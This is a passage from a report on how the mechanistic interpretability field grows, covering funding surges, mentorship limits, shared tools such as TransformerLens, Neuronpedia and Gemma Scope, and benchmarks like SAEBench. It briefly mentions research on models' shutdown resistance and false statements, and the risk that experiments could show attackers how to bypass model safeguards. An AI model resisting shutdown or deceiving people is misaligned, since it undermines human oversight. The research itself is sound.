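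*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines what happened to researchers. The table shows applications for new projects under the NIH's main grant for individual scientists.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
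| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |
| Applications needed per award won | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Between 1997 and 2003 the number of NIH awards rose by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent. More than half of the new money therefore went into larger grants rather than additional ones, though inflation accounts for some of the increase in size. When funding stopped growing, the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20 per cent, just as the scientists drawn in by the growth were applying for their own grants. Researchers responded by submitting more applications, which took time away from research and overloaded the colleagues who reviewed them.

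The youngest researchers fared worst. Principal investigators, the senior scientists who run labs, used the new money to hire postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates). The number of postdocs rose rapidly, with much of the increase coming from abroad, while the number of principal investigators barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but by the 2000s only 20 to 30 per cent could expect a position in academic research. The success rate for first-time grant applicants fell from 20.5 per cent in 2003 to 14.7 per cent in 2006.

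Freeman and Van Reenen found it hard to show that doubling the NIH budget raised scientific output. American labs' biomedical publications grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Nobody knows how many papers the labs would have published without the money, or whether the papers got better. Azoulay and colleagues' patent study shows that extra NIH money produced something useful, so the more likely conclusion is that the sudden surge bought less than the same sum would have if spread over a longer period.

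Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a model that economists use for factories:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t−1)

In this model, K is the number of researchers, I is the number who enter in a year, and δ is the share who leave. Under the model's assumptions, disruption rises more than in proportion to the speed of growth, so building five labs at once causes more than five times the disruption of building one.

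A field of 200 researchers that loses a tenth of them each year needs 20 entrants a year to stay the same size. To reach 400 within one year, it needs 220 entrants. After that it needs only 40 a year, so most of the training places it created go unfilled. If it grows by 40 a year for five years instead, it needs between 60 and 76 entrants a year. If disruption rises with the square of each year's growth, the slower route causes a fifth as much in total (5 × 40² against 200²).

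Growing slowly also loses research time, which matters more in AI safety than in medicine. The field that grows gradually has 160 fewer researchers after one year, 120 fewer after two, and so on, which adds up to 400 person-years of lost work. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems within two or three years might reasonably accept the disruption of growing quickly. But many of those person-years would have come from first-year researchers with too few supervisors, so the true loss is less than 400 person-years of normal work.

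Freeman and Van Reenen propose setting a target for the long-term level of research rather than a "doubling", and adding a small sum to each grant, which universities would save to support researchers when budgets level off. Interpretability funders could copy the second idea cheaply. Much of the field's money comes from investors and a few AI companies, and any of them could withdraw their support in a single bad year.

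### How people learn the work

Beginners need little preparation to get started. Nanda recommends spending at most a month on the basics, which include linear algebra, building a small language model's architecture from scratch, and the standard techniques. Many people learn these techniques from ARENA, a set of free coding tutorials. He then suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of a week or two, deciding after each sprint whether to continue. On this timetable, someone who already programs could attempt real research in about two months. They also don't need advanced mathematics. Nanda told Wiblin that, beyond linear algebra, he has used little more than basic probability, information theory and calculus.

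Researchers learn some skills much more slowly than others because the feedback takes longer. They know within minutes whether an experiment runs, but may need weeks to see that it was the wrong experiment. Finding out whether an idea was worth a project takes months, so even a full-time researcher gets only a few chances a year to improve at choosing ideas.

Mentors matter mainly for these slower skills. They can suggest a first project, say when to abandon it, and point out a mundane explanation the student overlooked. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. He does much of his mentoring through MATS, a programme in which trainees typically work full-time for several months on a paper under an experienced researcher. He told Wiblin that he takes on about eight people every six months. AI companies also train people through internships and junior posts.

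Nanda trains sixteen people a year, which is a lot for one mentor. The field of 200 that needed 220 entrants to double in a year would still require about 14 mentors working at that pace, and every trainee would have to stay in the field. Nanda also warns that many mentors aren't great researchers, or have judgement that doesn't suit interpretability.

Training new mentors also takes time, and more money doesn't shorten it. For example, a field with 20 mentors who each train four people a year can train 80 people a year. If a quarter of trainees can supervise others two years later, 20 of the first group become mentors in the third year and capacity doubles to 160. Paying for 160 places in the first year would instead give each mentor eight trainees, halving the attention each trainee receives.

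### Whether mentors, jobs or computing power are scarcest

Computing power looks like the least of the three problems for most projects. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability needs unusually little of it compared with frontier capabilities research, because nobody has to train a language model. Tools such as SAEs can take a lot of computing power to train, but a group can train one once and reuse it with little more. He also said that anyone outside a large company could have done his team's study of shutdown resistance on an open model. A group with money can also get computing power within days, but it can't find supervisors that quickly. Computing power is a bigger problem for work on the largest models, and renting hardware doesn't give outsiders access to the weights of unreleased ones.

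Jobs are harder to find than computers. The ten organisations in the 2025 headcount had 122 full-time-equivalent staff. If they grew by 21 per cent annually and replaced a tenth of their staff, they would hire about 38 people a year, and Nanda's trainees alone could fill two-fifths of those posts. The headcount is incomplete and predates Goodfire's latest funding round, so the real number of openings is larger. Even so, in September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's interpretability team wasn't hiring, and Nanda said only that his team would hopefully hire in early 2026.

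Some applicants are rejected because their engineering is too weak, not because there are too few jobs. Nanda says his team often turns down seemingly promising researchers for this reason. A large company needs people who can work in a huge codebase that thousands of others wrote, and two months of tutorials and small projects don't teach that. The same applicants might do well in a university group that works with small open models.

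The evidence on mentors is thinner but points the same way. Nanda tells everyone who emails him asking for mentorship to apply to his MATS stream, and he advises beginners to write to the first authors of papers instead of famous researchers. Josh Engels, who had recently joined his team, was happy to receive more such emails. So people a few years into the field still have some capacity to mentor, and better matching with beginners might use it at very little cost.

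A shortage of jobs is probably the main limit on absorbing new researchers at today's budgets, but after a large increase the main limit would be a shortage of mentors. Funders can create jobs by paying for them, but creating enough of them would worsen the shortage of experienced supervisors. This happened at the NIH, where labs filled with postdocs while the number of senior scientists stayed roughly the same. After such an increase, paying experienced researchers to supervise, or letting company staff take time off to do it, would help more than funding another scholarship. Most of this evidence comes from one mentor in 2025, who sees unusually strong applicants, and the balance may have shifted since.

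### What it costs to change someone's topic

Funders could avoid much of the training problem by recruiting established scientists from neighbouring fields. They could also use grants to move interpretability researchers from crowded topics to neglected ones. Both approaches depend on scientists being willing to change fields or topics for funding.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, the economist Kyle Myers (2019) summarises a study of NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Much as Azoulay and colleagues did, he used unrelated budget limits to compare winners with equally good applicants who lost. The winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

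Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. For each competition, he knew how much money was on offer, how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the topic, and who applied. He could estimate how much scientists dislike switching by comparing the large grants they passed up on unfamiliar topics with the small ones they competed for on familiar topics. He estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, a shift he often saw in the data. An early abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the amount needed for a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year.

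Familiarity with the topic mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply for targeted grants. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. But the published version of the study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than offset the cost of getting them to switch.

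The $4 million figure must be too high for most interpretability researchers. A biologist who changes topic may have to replace equipment, staff and animals, while DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs within months and kept the same computers. Young researchers also have less to give up by changing topic. The figure may be more accurate for a professor whose students are halfway through their theses, and AI Forge wants to attract people like this. Based on Myers's evidence, AI Forge's funding, which is capped at $1.5 million per project, will probably attract mainly groups that already do something close to interpretability.

 

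Temperament also limits how easily researchers can switch subfields. Nanda told Wiblin that people in AI safety overestimate how easy switching is. He thinks he would be much less effective elsewhere, partly because interpretability's quick experiments keep him motivated. He advises people with no strong preference between topics to choose a more neglected one. Funders who want to change the mix of research would probably get more for their money by influencing these people before they specialise than by paying specialists to move.

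### Whether large fields ignore new ideas

More researchers write more papers, but each reader has no more time to read them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this can slow a field's progress. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors stay close to famous work. New ideas also arrive too fast for any of them to hold people's attention long enough to spread.

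They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. One of their measures was disruption, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on. Their estimates change greatly with the number of papers a field publishes in a year:

| | 1,000 papers | 10,000 papers | 100,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that disrupt more than they develop earlier work | 49% | 27% | 13% |
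| Papers in the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

The list of leading papers also changed less from year to year in large fields. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

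Fields usually grow as they age, so age might explain the pattern instead. Chu and Evans found that field size had an effect beyond that of time. Veteran scientists also cited the famous papers more often as their fields grew, which is hard to attribute to a new generation's habits. These findings don't rule out other causes, however. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* raises the possibility that a small new field explores until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then makes growth possible. In that case, a stable list of leading papers would be a sign of success.

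Mechanistic interpretability is much too small for these estimates to apply directly. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 100 tagged papers from 2025, a tenth of the smallest size in the table. If this kind of crowding affects interpretability papers, it probably comes from machine learning as a whole, since the five conferences they covered accepted 19,800 papers that year and the same reviewers have to read them.

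Citation counts are also a poor measure of this field. Databases of journals and conferences tend to miss its blog posts and company reports. A paper that refutes a method usually cites the paper that introduced it, so the SAE papers gained citations from work that criticized them as well as work that built on them. And because the field has so few papers, one popular release from Anthropic can reorder the whole citation ranking.

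Even a small field can put too many people on one idea, as interpretability researchers did with SAEs when the field had a couple of hundred people at most. Habit can also keep researchers on a topic for too long. Nanda told Wiblin that some people still do the kind of work that was popular three years earlier, such as interpreting how tiny models solve small algorithmic tasks, which he no longer finds very productive.

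### Careers and commercial incentives

People who work on AI safety disagree about why so many newcomers choose interpretability. Some argue that it prepares people better than any other safety research for ordinary machine-learning jobs, which pay extremely well. They say companies like to sponsor junior interpretability posts because they know how to judge the work, other engineers respect it, and some of the trainees may later help build more capable models. On this view, interpretability has plenty of researchers for reasons that have little to do with how much the research helps safety.

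Others doubt that companies think this way. One sceptic guessed that direct commercial benefit explains less than half of the funding for safety staff at AI companies who focus on preventing an AI takeover. He thought it unlikely that anyone at Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers hoping to move them to capabilities work, but found this a plausible motive for junior hiring at Anthropic. He also accepted that individuals may enter the field to build skills and leave later. Another participant suggested that an existing interest in machine-learning engineering may lead people to choose safety work that uses it, rather than the work leading them to engineering.

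Both sides offered only personal experience. Investors' enthusiasm for Goodfire isn't evidence of why young researchers choose the subject. Nanda's explanation, that the problems are appealing and the teaching material is good, doesn't depend on commercial motives.

For a funder, what trainees do afterwards matters more than their motives. If a training place costs $60,000, each new safety researcher costs $60,000 if every trainee stays in the field, $90,000 if a third leave for ordinary engineering jobs, and $180,000 if two-thirds leave. Those who leave might still help by bringing safety knowledge into product teams, or do harm by speeding up the development of systems that interpretability researchers are trying to catch up with. Training programmes could settle much of the argument by publishing where their trainees work two and five years later.

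### Concentrating researchers or spreading them out

When many people work on the same method, they find its faults sooner. They can run each other's code and don't have to translate between sets of terms. Nanda and his collaborators could replicate Anthropic's global workspace results on another company's model partly because both groups used similar concepts and tools. A promising idea may also need many people working on it, since Chu and Evans's argument implies that scattered attention can make a good idea fail as easily as overload can.

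Having researchers pursue different approaches protects the field against being wrong about its basic assumptions. Nanda told Wiblin that he had become less confident that he could predict the right level at which to study a model. He thought individual neurons, SAE features, simple probes and the model's written reasoning all had a decent chance of being useful, and he wanted researchers to try diverse approaches. The argument for diversity is strongest where nobody has a good test of whether a method works, because a hundred people can then spend years improving a bad one. If a practical test can expose a bad method within weeks, the same number of people can try it without wasting much work.

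It makes sense to concentrate researchers on checking a result that many others plan to build on, but to spread them across different methods when they are developing something new. A funder with money for 20 new researchers might assign five to look for flaws in the most popular method and 15 to work on several alternatives, though these numbers are arbitrary. Researchers who choose their own projects are unlikely to divide up this way, because a student who spends a year on an unpopular method that fails has little to show an employer.

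New researchers don't automatically bring new approaches. Beginners borrow their mentor's ideas, and Nanda encourages this, suggesting that they predict what the mentor will say and then compare it with the mentor's answer. This is a sensible way to learn judgement, but if ten mentors who all favour the same method train a hundred people, those people will favour it too. A funder who wants more variety needs more varied mentors, and could, for example, pay a neuroscientist or a statistician to supervise their first interpretability students.

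## Shared software, models and data

To run an experiment, a researcher needs software that gives access to a model's internals, and often a trained dictionary of features as well. If every group built these for itself, a field of 50 groups would do the same work 50 times. Shared tools avoid this, and each tool saves more work in a larger field. This is one of the better reasons to expect more progress from a larger field, but shared tools also have drawbacks, such as drawing everyone towards the same few models.

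### What an experiment needs

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the prompt "The truth is the" and set three of its neurons to a high value while it ran. This reversed the meaning of the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie". To run an experiment like this, a researcher has to pause the model partway through its computation, read or overwrite some activations, let the model continue, and compare the output with the usual one. Commercial AI services don't allow this because they return only the output. The standard software for open models does, but researchers have to write extra code for each place in the model they want to read or change.

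Larger projects need more than access to activations:

| What the researcher needs | Shared resource | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| To read and change activations in a model that fits on the group's own computers | TransformerLens | Writing special code for each model |
| To do the same in a very large model | nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric | Running a cluster of expensive chips |
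| To train and load SAEs | SAELens | Writing the training code |
| Trained dictionaries of features | Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Training hundreds of SAEs |
| To look up what a feature responds to | Neuronpedia | Collecting and labelling examples for each feature |
| To trace a circuit through a model | circuit-tracer | Rebuilding Anthropic's method from its papers |

### Software for opening up a model

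Anthropic's researchers had good software for interpretability research before outsiders did. Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah built an internal tool called Garcon, which let colleagues inspect and alter the company's large models. Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, and was so frustrated by the open-source tools that he wrote his own library, TransformerLens. He based its main features on Garcon. The library's credits list several people but no funder.

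The TransformerLens library first supported models built like GPT-2, and its third version can load more than 9,000 open models from over 50 families, though that total probably includes many variants of the same few models. The free ARENA tutorials use the library, so many newcomers learn it in their first weeks. TransformerLens saves researchers' time more than computing time. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same experiment with four libraries, including TransformerLens and their own, the speeds were mostly similar.

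TransformerLens doesn't remove the need for hardware that can hold a large model. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte chips that well-equipped university labs use. The researcher also has to split the model across those chips and adapt the experiment to the split. David Bau's group at Northeastern University and its collaborators built nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to take over this work. The researcher writes the experiment on a laptop, and nnsight turns it into a short file that lists which activations to read, what to calculate from them and where to put the results back. NDIF's servers, which already have the model loaded, run the experiment and return only the values the researcher requested.

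Many people can use one copy of a model on NDIF at once because each experiment leaves the original unchanged. Garcon needed a separate copy for every user. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, sending the work to NDIF was faster than loading the model on a reserved machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, and most of its computing runs on DeltaAI, a machine at an American supercomputing centre. Open Philanthropy also supported several of the researchers.

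SAELens does a similar job for sparse autoencoders. TransformerLens had its own SAE functions until version 2, when its developers moved them to SAELens. David Chanin develops SAELens, which now belongs to Decode Research, a non-profit with two full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 headcount. Decode collects public donations for SAELens and Neuronpedia together.

### Trained dictionaries

Software is easy to copy once written, but training a dictionary also takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that the computing power required had limited SAE research outside industry. Earlier work on modern models mostly covered one layer, and some of it used company models that outsiders couldn't study. Google DeepMind trained dictionaries for every layer of two open models and released them under a licence that lets anyone use them. Training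 them took more than 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes (over 20 million gigabytes) of activations.

Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2 and trained over a trillion parameters in total. At $20 per terabyte per month, roughly what cloud companies charge, the storage alone would cost $2.2 million a month.

The new suite also has many more transcoders, small networks that imitate part of a layer's computation instead of rewriting its activations. They let researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. The first suite had ordinary transcoders for only one model, while the second has them for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3. Some transcoders span all the layers, and their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Google DeepMind therefore trained these only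 for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, even after finding ways to reduce the computation. Few university groups could have trained the full suite, even with many more students.

It is hard to say how much research these releases made possible. DeepMind points to studies that used the first suite to investigate false statements by models, find secret information stored in a model, and train safer models. Smith and colleagues also used the suite to compare SAEs with linear probes, which helped researchers identify flaws in SAEs. Outsiders could run similar tests without training anything.

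### Browsing features and tracing circuits

A dictionary of a million features is of little use until researchers can look up what each feature responds to. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data from OpenAI and Nanda. He first made an online game in which players labelled neurons. They wrote more than 10,000 explanations, and half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. But Lin (2025) explains in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the game served only one narrow research question, so he closed it in early 2024 and began building tools for researchers.

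On the Neuronpedia website, researchers can search for a feature by describing it or by typing a passage that should activate it, read the texts on which it is most active, and strengthen it to see how the model's behavior changes. The site covers more than 50 million features and other directions. Its funders include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. By April 2026, the project's code had 794 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and people had made 98 copies to modify, according to ecosyste.ms. These figures indicate interest in the project but don't measure how many results depended on it.

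Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed circuit-tracer, the last tool in the table, during an Anthropic fellowship. It produces attribution graphs like the one that shows "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". Anthropic published the method in March 2025, and by June outsiders could use it on a small Gemma 2 model through Neuronpedia. At first circuit-tracer worked with only a few models. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that it could run on any model in the most widely used open-source library, once someone wrote a short file describing the model's parts.

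Circuit tracing on Gemma 3 depended on four organisations' work. Google supplied the transcoders, Anthropic's fellows wrote circuit-tracer, the NDIF team wrote the software that connects it to new models, and Decode put the result on a public website. Such sharing also helps new methods spread faster. Anthropic published its Jacobian lens paper in July 2026, and Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a version of the lens for open models on 10 July.

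### How the saving grows with the field

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 teams would each spend 8 weeks writing their own software for the same task. A shared tool would take 100 team-weeks to build, and each team would need 1 week to learn it. The net saving is:

50 × 8 − 100 − 50 × 1 = 250 team-weeks

With N teams, the net saving is 7N − 100 weeks, because each team saves 8 weeks and spends 1, while building the tool takes 100 weeks however many teams use it.

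| Teams | Net saving (team-weeks) | Net saving per team (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 | −3 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 250 | 5 |
| 100 | 600 | 6 |
| 200 | 1,300 | 6.5 |

When the field doubles from 50 to 100 teams, the saving grows by a factor of 2.4. More teams therefore make a tool more worthwhile, and a good tool in turn makes it easier for new teams to start. In the idea production function, sharing the cost of a tool raises the duplication exponent λ, while crowding and repeated work lower it.

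This effect soon weakens, however. No team can save more than 7 weeks, and growth from 100 teams to 200 saves each team only another half-week. Most of the further benefit comes from tools that wouldn't be worth building in a small field. If a tool also saved each team 7 weeks but took 600 team-weeks to build, a field of 50 teams would lose 250 team-weeks overall by building it, while a field of 100 would gain 100.

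The example also shows why teams often don't build such tools. The team that builds one works for 100 weeks and saves itself 8, while the other teams get most of the benefit. It needs another reason to build the tool, such as Nanda's frustration, a foundation's grant or a company's wish to see its models studied. A funder who pays for one good tool may therefore speed up the field more than one who spends the same money on another research team.

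Shared software helps progress only if it saves time on research worth doing. Saving eight weeks on a mistaken approach increases output but not progress, and readily available tools can make that approach more attractive. By 2025 a beginner could download an SAE, its labels and a tutorial for free, while someone with a new idea for dividing up activations had to start from scratch. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the ARENA course will switch to the new suite. Students will probably keep learning SAEs partly because the materials are so good, even though DeepMind's team has cut back its SAE research.

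### Evidence from microbes, mice and motion sensors

Nobody has measured how much shared tools speed up interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue by analogy with other fields, where scientists have opened up new research by pooling money for instruments and databases. Three studies of other sciences estimate the effect of making a research resource easier to get.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which check, store and distribute living materials such as cell lines and microbes. Scientists are more likely to deposit important materials, which would bias a simple comparison, so Furman and Stern looked at collections that moved to a centre for unrelated reasons, such as an institution losing its funding. They compared citations to the papers describing these materials before and after the move, using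 similar papers whose materials had not moved as a control group. Citations rose by more than half after the move. Since the discoveries themselves had not changed, the gain came from easier access and from researchers' greater confidence that they were getting the right material.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) studied the effect of easier access to genetically engineered mice. DuPont held rights to two important kinds and restricted how academics could use and share them, until agreements with the NIH in the late 1990s removed many of the restrictions. The study compared later citations to papers about these mice with citations to papers about other engineered mice. It found that research building on the affected mice increased, and that much of the increase came from scientists who had not worked with them before and who took the research in new directions.

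The third case is the Kinect, a cheap motion sensor that Microsoft launched for its Xbox games console in November 2010. Within days, hobbyists worked out how to connect it to ordinary computers, so researchers could do motion-sensing work without specialised equipment. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, compared research on motion sensing with research in related areas before and after the launch. The sensor brought in people from outside the field, who often worked with the existing experts.

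The mouse and Kinect studies matter most for interpretability because they suggest that cheap tools can bring in new ideas as well as more people. A field that recruits mainly through a few mentors needs this. But all three studies measure output, using papers or citations. Engineered mice also usually work as their makers describe, whereas researchers still disagree about what an SAE's features represent. Wide access to SAEs could therefore produce many papers that later turn out to be wrong.

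Someone could run a similar study on Gemma Scope. Gemma 2 gained a full set of dictionaries in July 2024, while other open models of about the same size did not. If papers about Gemma 2's internals then increased relative to papers about those models, the dictionaries probably contributed. The researcher would also have to check whether the total number of papers rose, since people might only have switched models.

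### Research gathers on the models that tools support

Some evidence suggests that researchers crowd around convenient models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open model in each. In 60.6 per cent of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Much better open models were available by then. They suggest that the difficulty of running large models explains part of the gap, and NDIF is meant to reduce that difficulty.

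The range of models has improved since that survey. Neuronpedia covered 11 models in March 2025 and lists 40 on its 2026 home page. But 18 of those are versions of Google's Gemma and 12 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so two companies supply three-quarters of the list. If Gemma has a quirk that other models lack, a researcher who uses only the most convenient tools may mistake it for a general fact about language models.

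Tools can favour one type of network as well. TransformerLens has experimental support for Mamba, a model design that doesn't use attention in the usual way. The developers wrote 81 tests for it, but the separate checks they use to verify models are written for transformers and don't cover Mamba. They will return to the problem if such designs become a priority or a user asks. This is a sensible use of limited time, but researchers who study unusual networks get less help than those who study another version of Qwen.

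Researchers who study the same model can compare their results directly. They can avoid most of the danger of generalizing from one model by repeating important experiments on another, as Nanda did with the global workspace results.

### Errors reach every user

A mistake in a shared software library can affect every team that uses it, whereas teams that write their own software make different mistakes. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, software that gives researchers 34 standard places to read or change activations in any supported model. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that Decode checked interp-engine by comparing its output with that of other interpretability software on more than 50 models. Decode found several incorrect outputs in the other tools and helped to fix them. Lin doesn't say which published results, if any, the errors affected.

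In the invented example, an error that delayed each of the 50 teams by 3 weeks would use up 150 of the 250 team-weeks saved, but the tool would still be worth having. An error that nobody noticed would be worse, because 50 papers with the same mistake would appear to confirm each other.

Some differences between tools can confuse people even though they aren't errors. Older versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights when loading it, but version 3 leaves them unchanged by default. A student who repeats an old experiment with version 3 can therefore get different activations from the same model unless they turn on a compatibility setting.

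Shared dictionaries spread flaws in the same way. The first Gemma Scope had feature absorption, in which a narrow feature stops a broader one from activating. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate "snake" feature activates instead. Every project that used the dictionary's broad feature to find such words would miss some. Google used a different training method for the second Gemma Scope to reduce the problem.

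The best protection is to have two independent tools for the same job, as the interp-engine comparison shows. In the invented example, a second tool would take another 100 team-weeks to build, cutting the saving to 150 team-weeks. A field of 15 teams couldn't spare that much work, but a field of 200 easily could.

### Few people maintain the tools

Researchers advance their careers by publishing papers, and fixing someone else's bug or adding support for a new model seldom leads to one. This maintenance still has to continue, because each new family of models can break old software. If the hypothetical tool needed 20 team-weeks of maintenance a year, maintaining it for five years would take as much work as building it did.

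Interpretability's main tools depend on very few people. TransformerLens passed from Nanda to Joseph Bloom, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson now maintain it. Neuronpedia began with small donations through the Manifund project *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. When an early three-month grant was about to run out, Lin was paying some of the bills himself. In 2025 he paused most major changes for two months to prepare the code for public release. He hoped researchers would then add their own features, because joint projects with them were "bottlenecked on our engineering resources".

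That bottleneck can delay the use of much larger investments. Almost six weeks after Google announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, Neuronpedia, a tiny non-profit, was still uploading descriptions of Gemma Scope 2's features and expected to finish in mid-February. People who wanted to browse all the results had to wait. Paying for one more engineer at Neuronpedia might have helped more researchers than another set of dictionaries.

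AI systems are starting to ease this shortage. Decode used them, under supervision, to build interp-engine, and Decode encourages outside contributors to use them too. But someone still has to check code that takes little effort to write, and more code requires more checking.

### The strongest models stay closed

None of these tools lets an outsider study the internals of a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this a key limitation of NDIF. They think companies could run a similar service, because researchers would send in experiments and receive results without getting the weights. Companies would still worry that well-chosen experiments might reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to bypass a model's safeguards.

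Companies have instead released methods and applied them to open models. Neuronpedia lets visitors browse Anthropic's attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can generate new ones only for open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, May 2026) describes a newer Anthropic tool that translates activations into English. One network describes the activations, and a second tries to rebuild them from that description. Anthropic trained public versions for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The descriptions can be wrong, and Lin and Chanin ask for reliable tests that are hard to cheat.

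Even the open models are expensive to share. Neuronpedia initially limited each user of the translation tool to 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens in each, unless they asked for more. At that rate, a researcher would need about 5 hours to go through a transcript of 10,000 tokens, and about 22 days of continuous use for 100 such transcripts. Faster software should help, and Lin says interp-engine lets Neuronpedia raise its limits. But this kind of service needs roughly twice as much computing power for twice as many users, so unlike a software library, it doesn't become much cheaper per person as the field grows.

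The largest open models remain difficult for most groups to study. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified software for running models to apply standard interpretability methods to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking in one overnight run. Goodfire has $207 million from investors and can hire engineers for this work, but a student depends on someone sharing the modified software. Even with it, the student's findings about an open model might not hold for the closed systems that safety researchers worry about most.

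## Benchmarks, publication and divided research communities

With shared software, a newcomer can run an experiment within days, but it is harder to know which earlier results are sound enough to build on. Mechanistic interpretability has few tests that everyone accepts, so rival explanations of the same behaviour can coexist for years.

Adding researchers does not solve this problem by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers propose 20 improvements to a method each year and that 5 of them help. If the available test passes 60 per cent of the good ideas and 40 per cent of the bad ones, 3 good ideas and 6 bad ones survive. A newcomer who picks one of these has a one-in-three chance of getting a good idea, and a project that relies on three of them has about a 4 per cent chance that all three are sound. Doubling the number of researchers would double both the good and the bad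 ideas, so these chances would not change. A test that passed 90 per cent of the good ideas and 10 per cent of the bad ones would raise the newcomer's chance to 75 per cent and the project's to 42 per cent.

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule for comparing different methods. Researchers have built several for interpretability since 2024 and have begun to check whether these benchmarks work.

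### SAEBench

Designers of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used to judge a new design mainly by how closely it reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. As Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, an SAE could get a perfect score on this measure without teaching researchers anything. With unlimited features, it could give every possible list of activations its own feature and so reconstruct each list with only one active feature.

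SAEBench scores each SAE in eight ways:

| Metric | What the researchers do | What a good score should mean |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the model on the SAE's reconstruction instead of its activations | The SAE keeps what the model needs to predict text |
| Automated interpretability | Have an AI model describe a feature, then predict which texts activate it | The feature has a clear meaning |
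| Sparse probing | Classify texts using only a few features | Single features match familiar concepts |
| Absorption | Look for words on which a first-letter feature wrongly stays silent | Broad features work on all their examples |
| RAVEL | Try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still expect Parisians to speak French | Related facts have separate features |
| Unlearning | Suppress features linked to biology | The model loses one subject and keeps the others |
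| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switch off gender features in a classifier that has confused gender with profession | A few features hold the whole unwanted concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off one concept's features and see which classifiers get worse | Different concepts have different features |

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two small open models. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, came first on five of the eight metrics in the usual range of sparsity, even though they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other designs. For most other designs, enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction but left concepts less cleanly separated. Selecting for reconstruction alone would therefore have favored a different design and a larger dictionary,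 which would have made some of that design's faults worse.

SAEBench covers only concepts that have labelled examples, such as professions and first letters, and these are a tiny part of what a language model represents. Its results may not carry over between models either. The Matryoshka design's advantage on SCR appeared in Gemma 2 2B but not in the much smaller Pythia-160M. The unlearning score rests on one set of questions, because Gemma 2 2B did too badly on the others to show what it had forgotten. SAEBench also ranks SAEs against each other, and simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, so even the top-ranked SAE may do worse than a method that doesn't use one.

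### An audit of the benchmark

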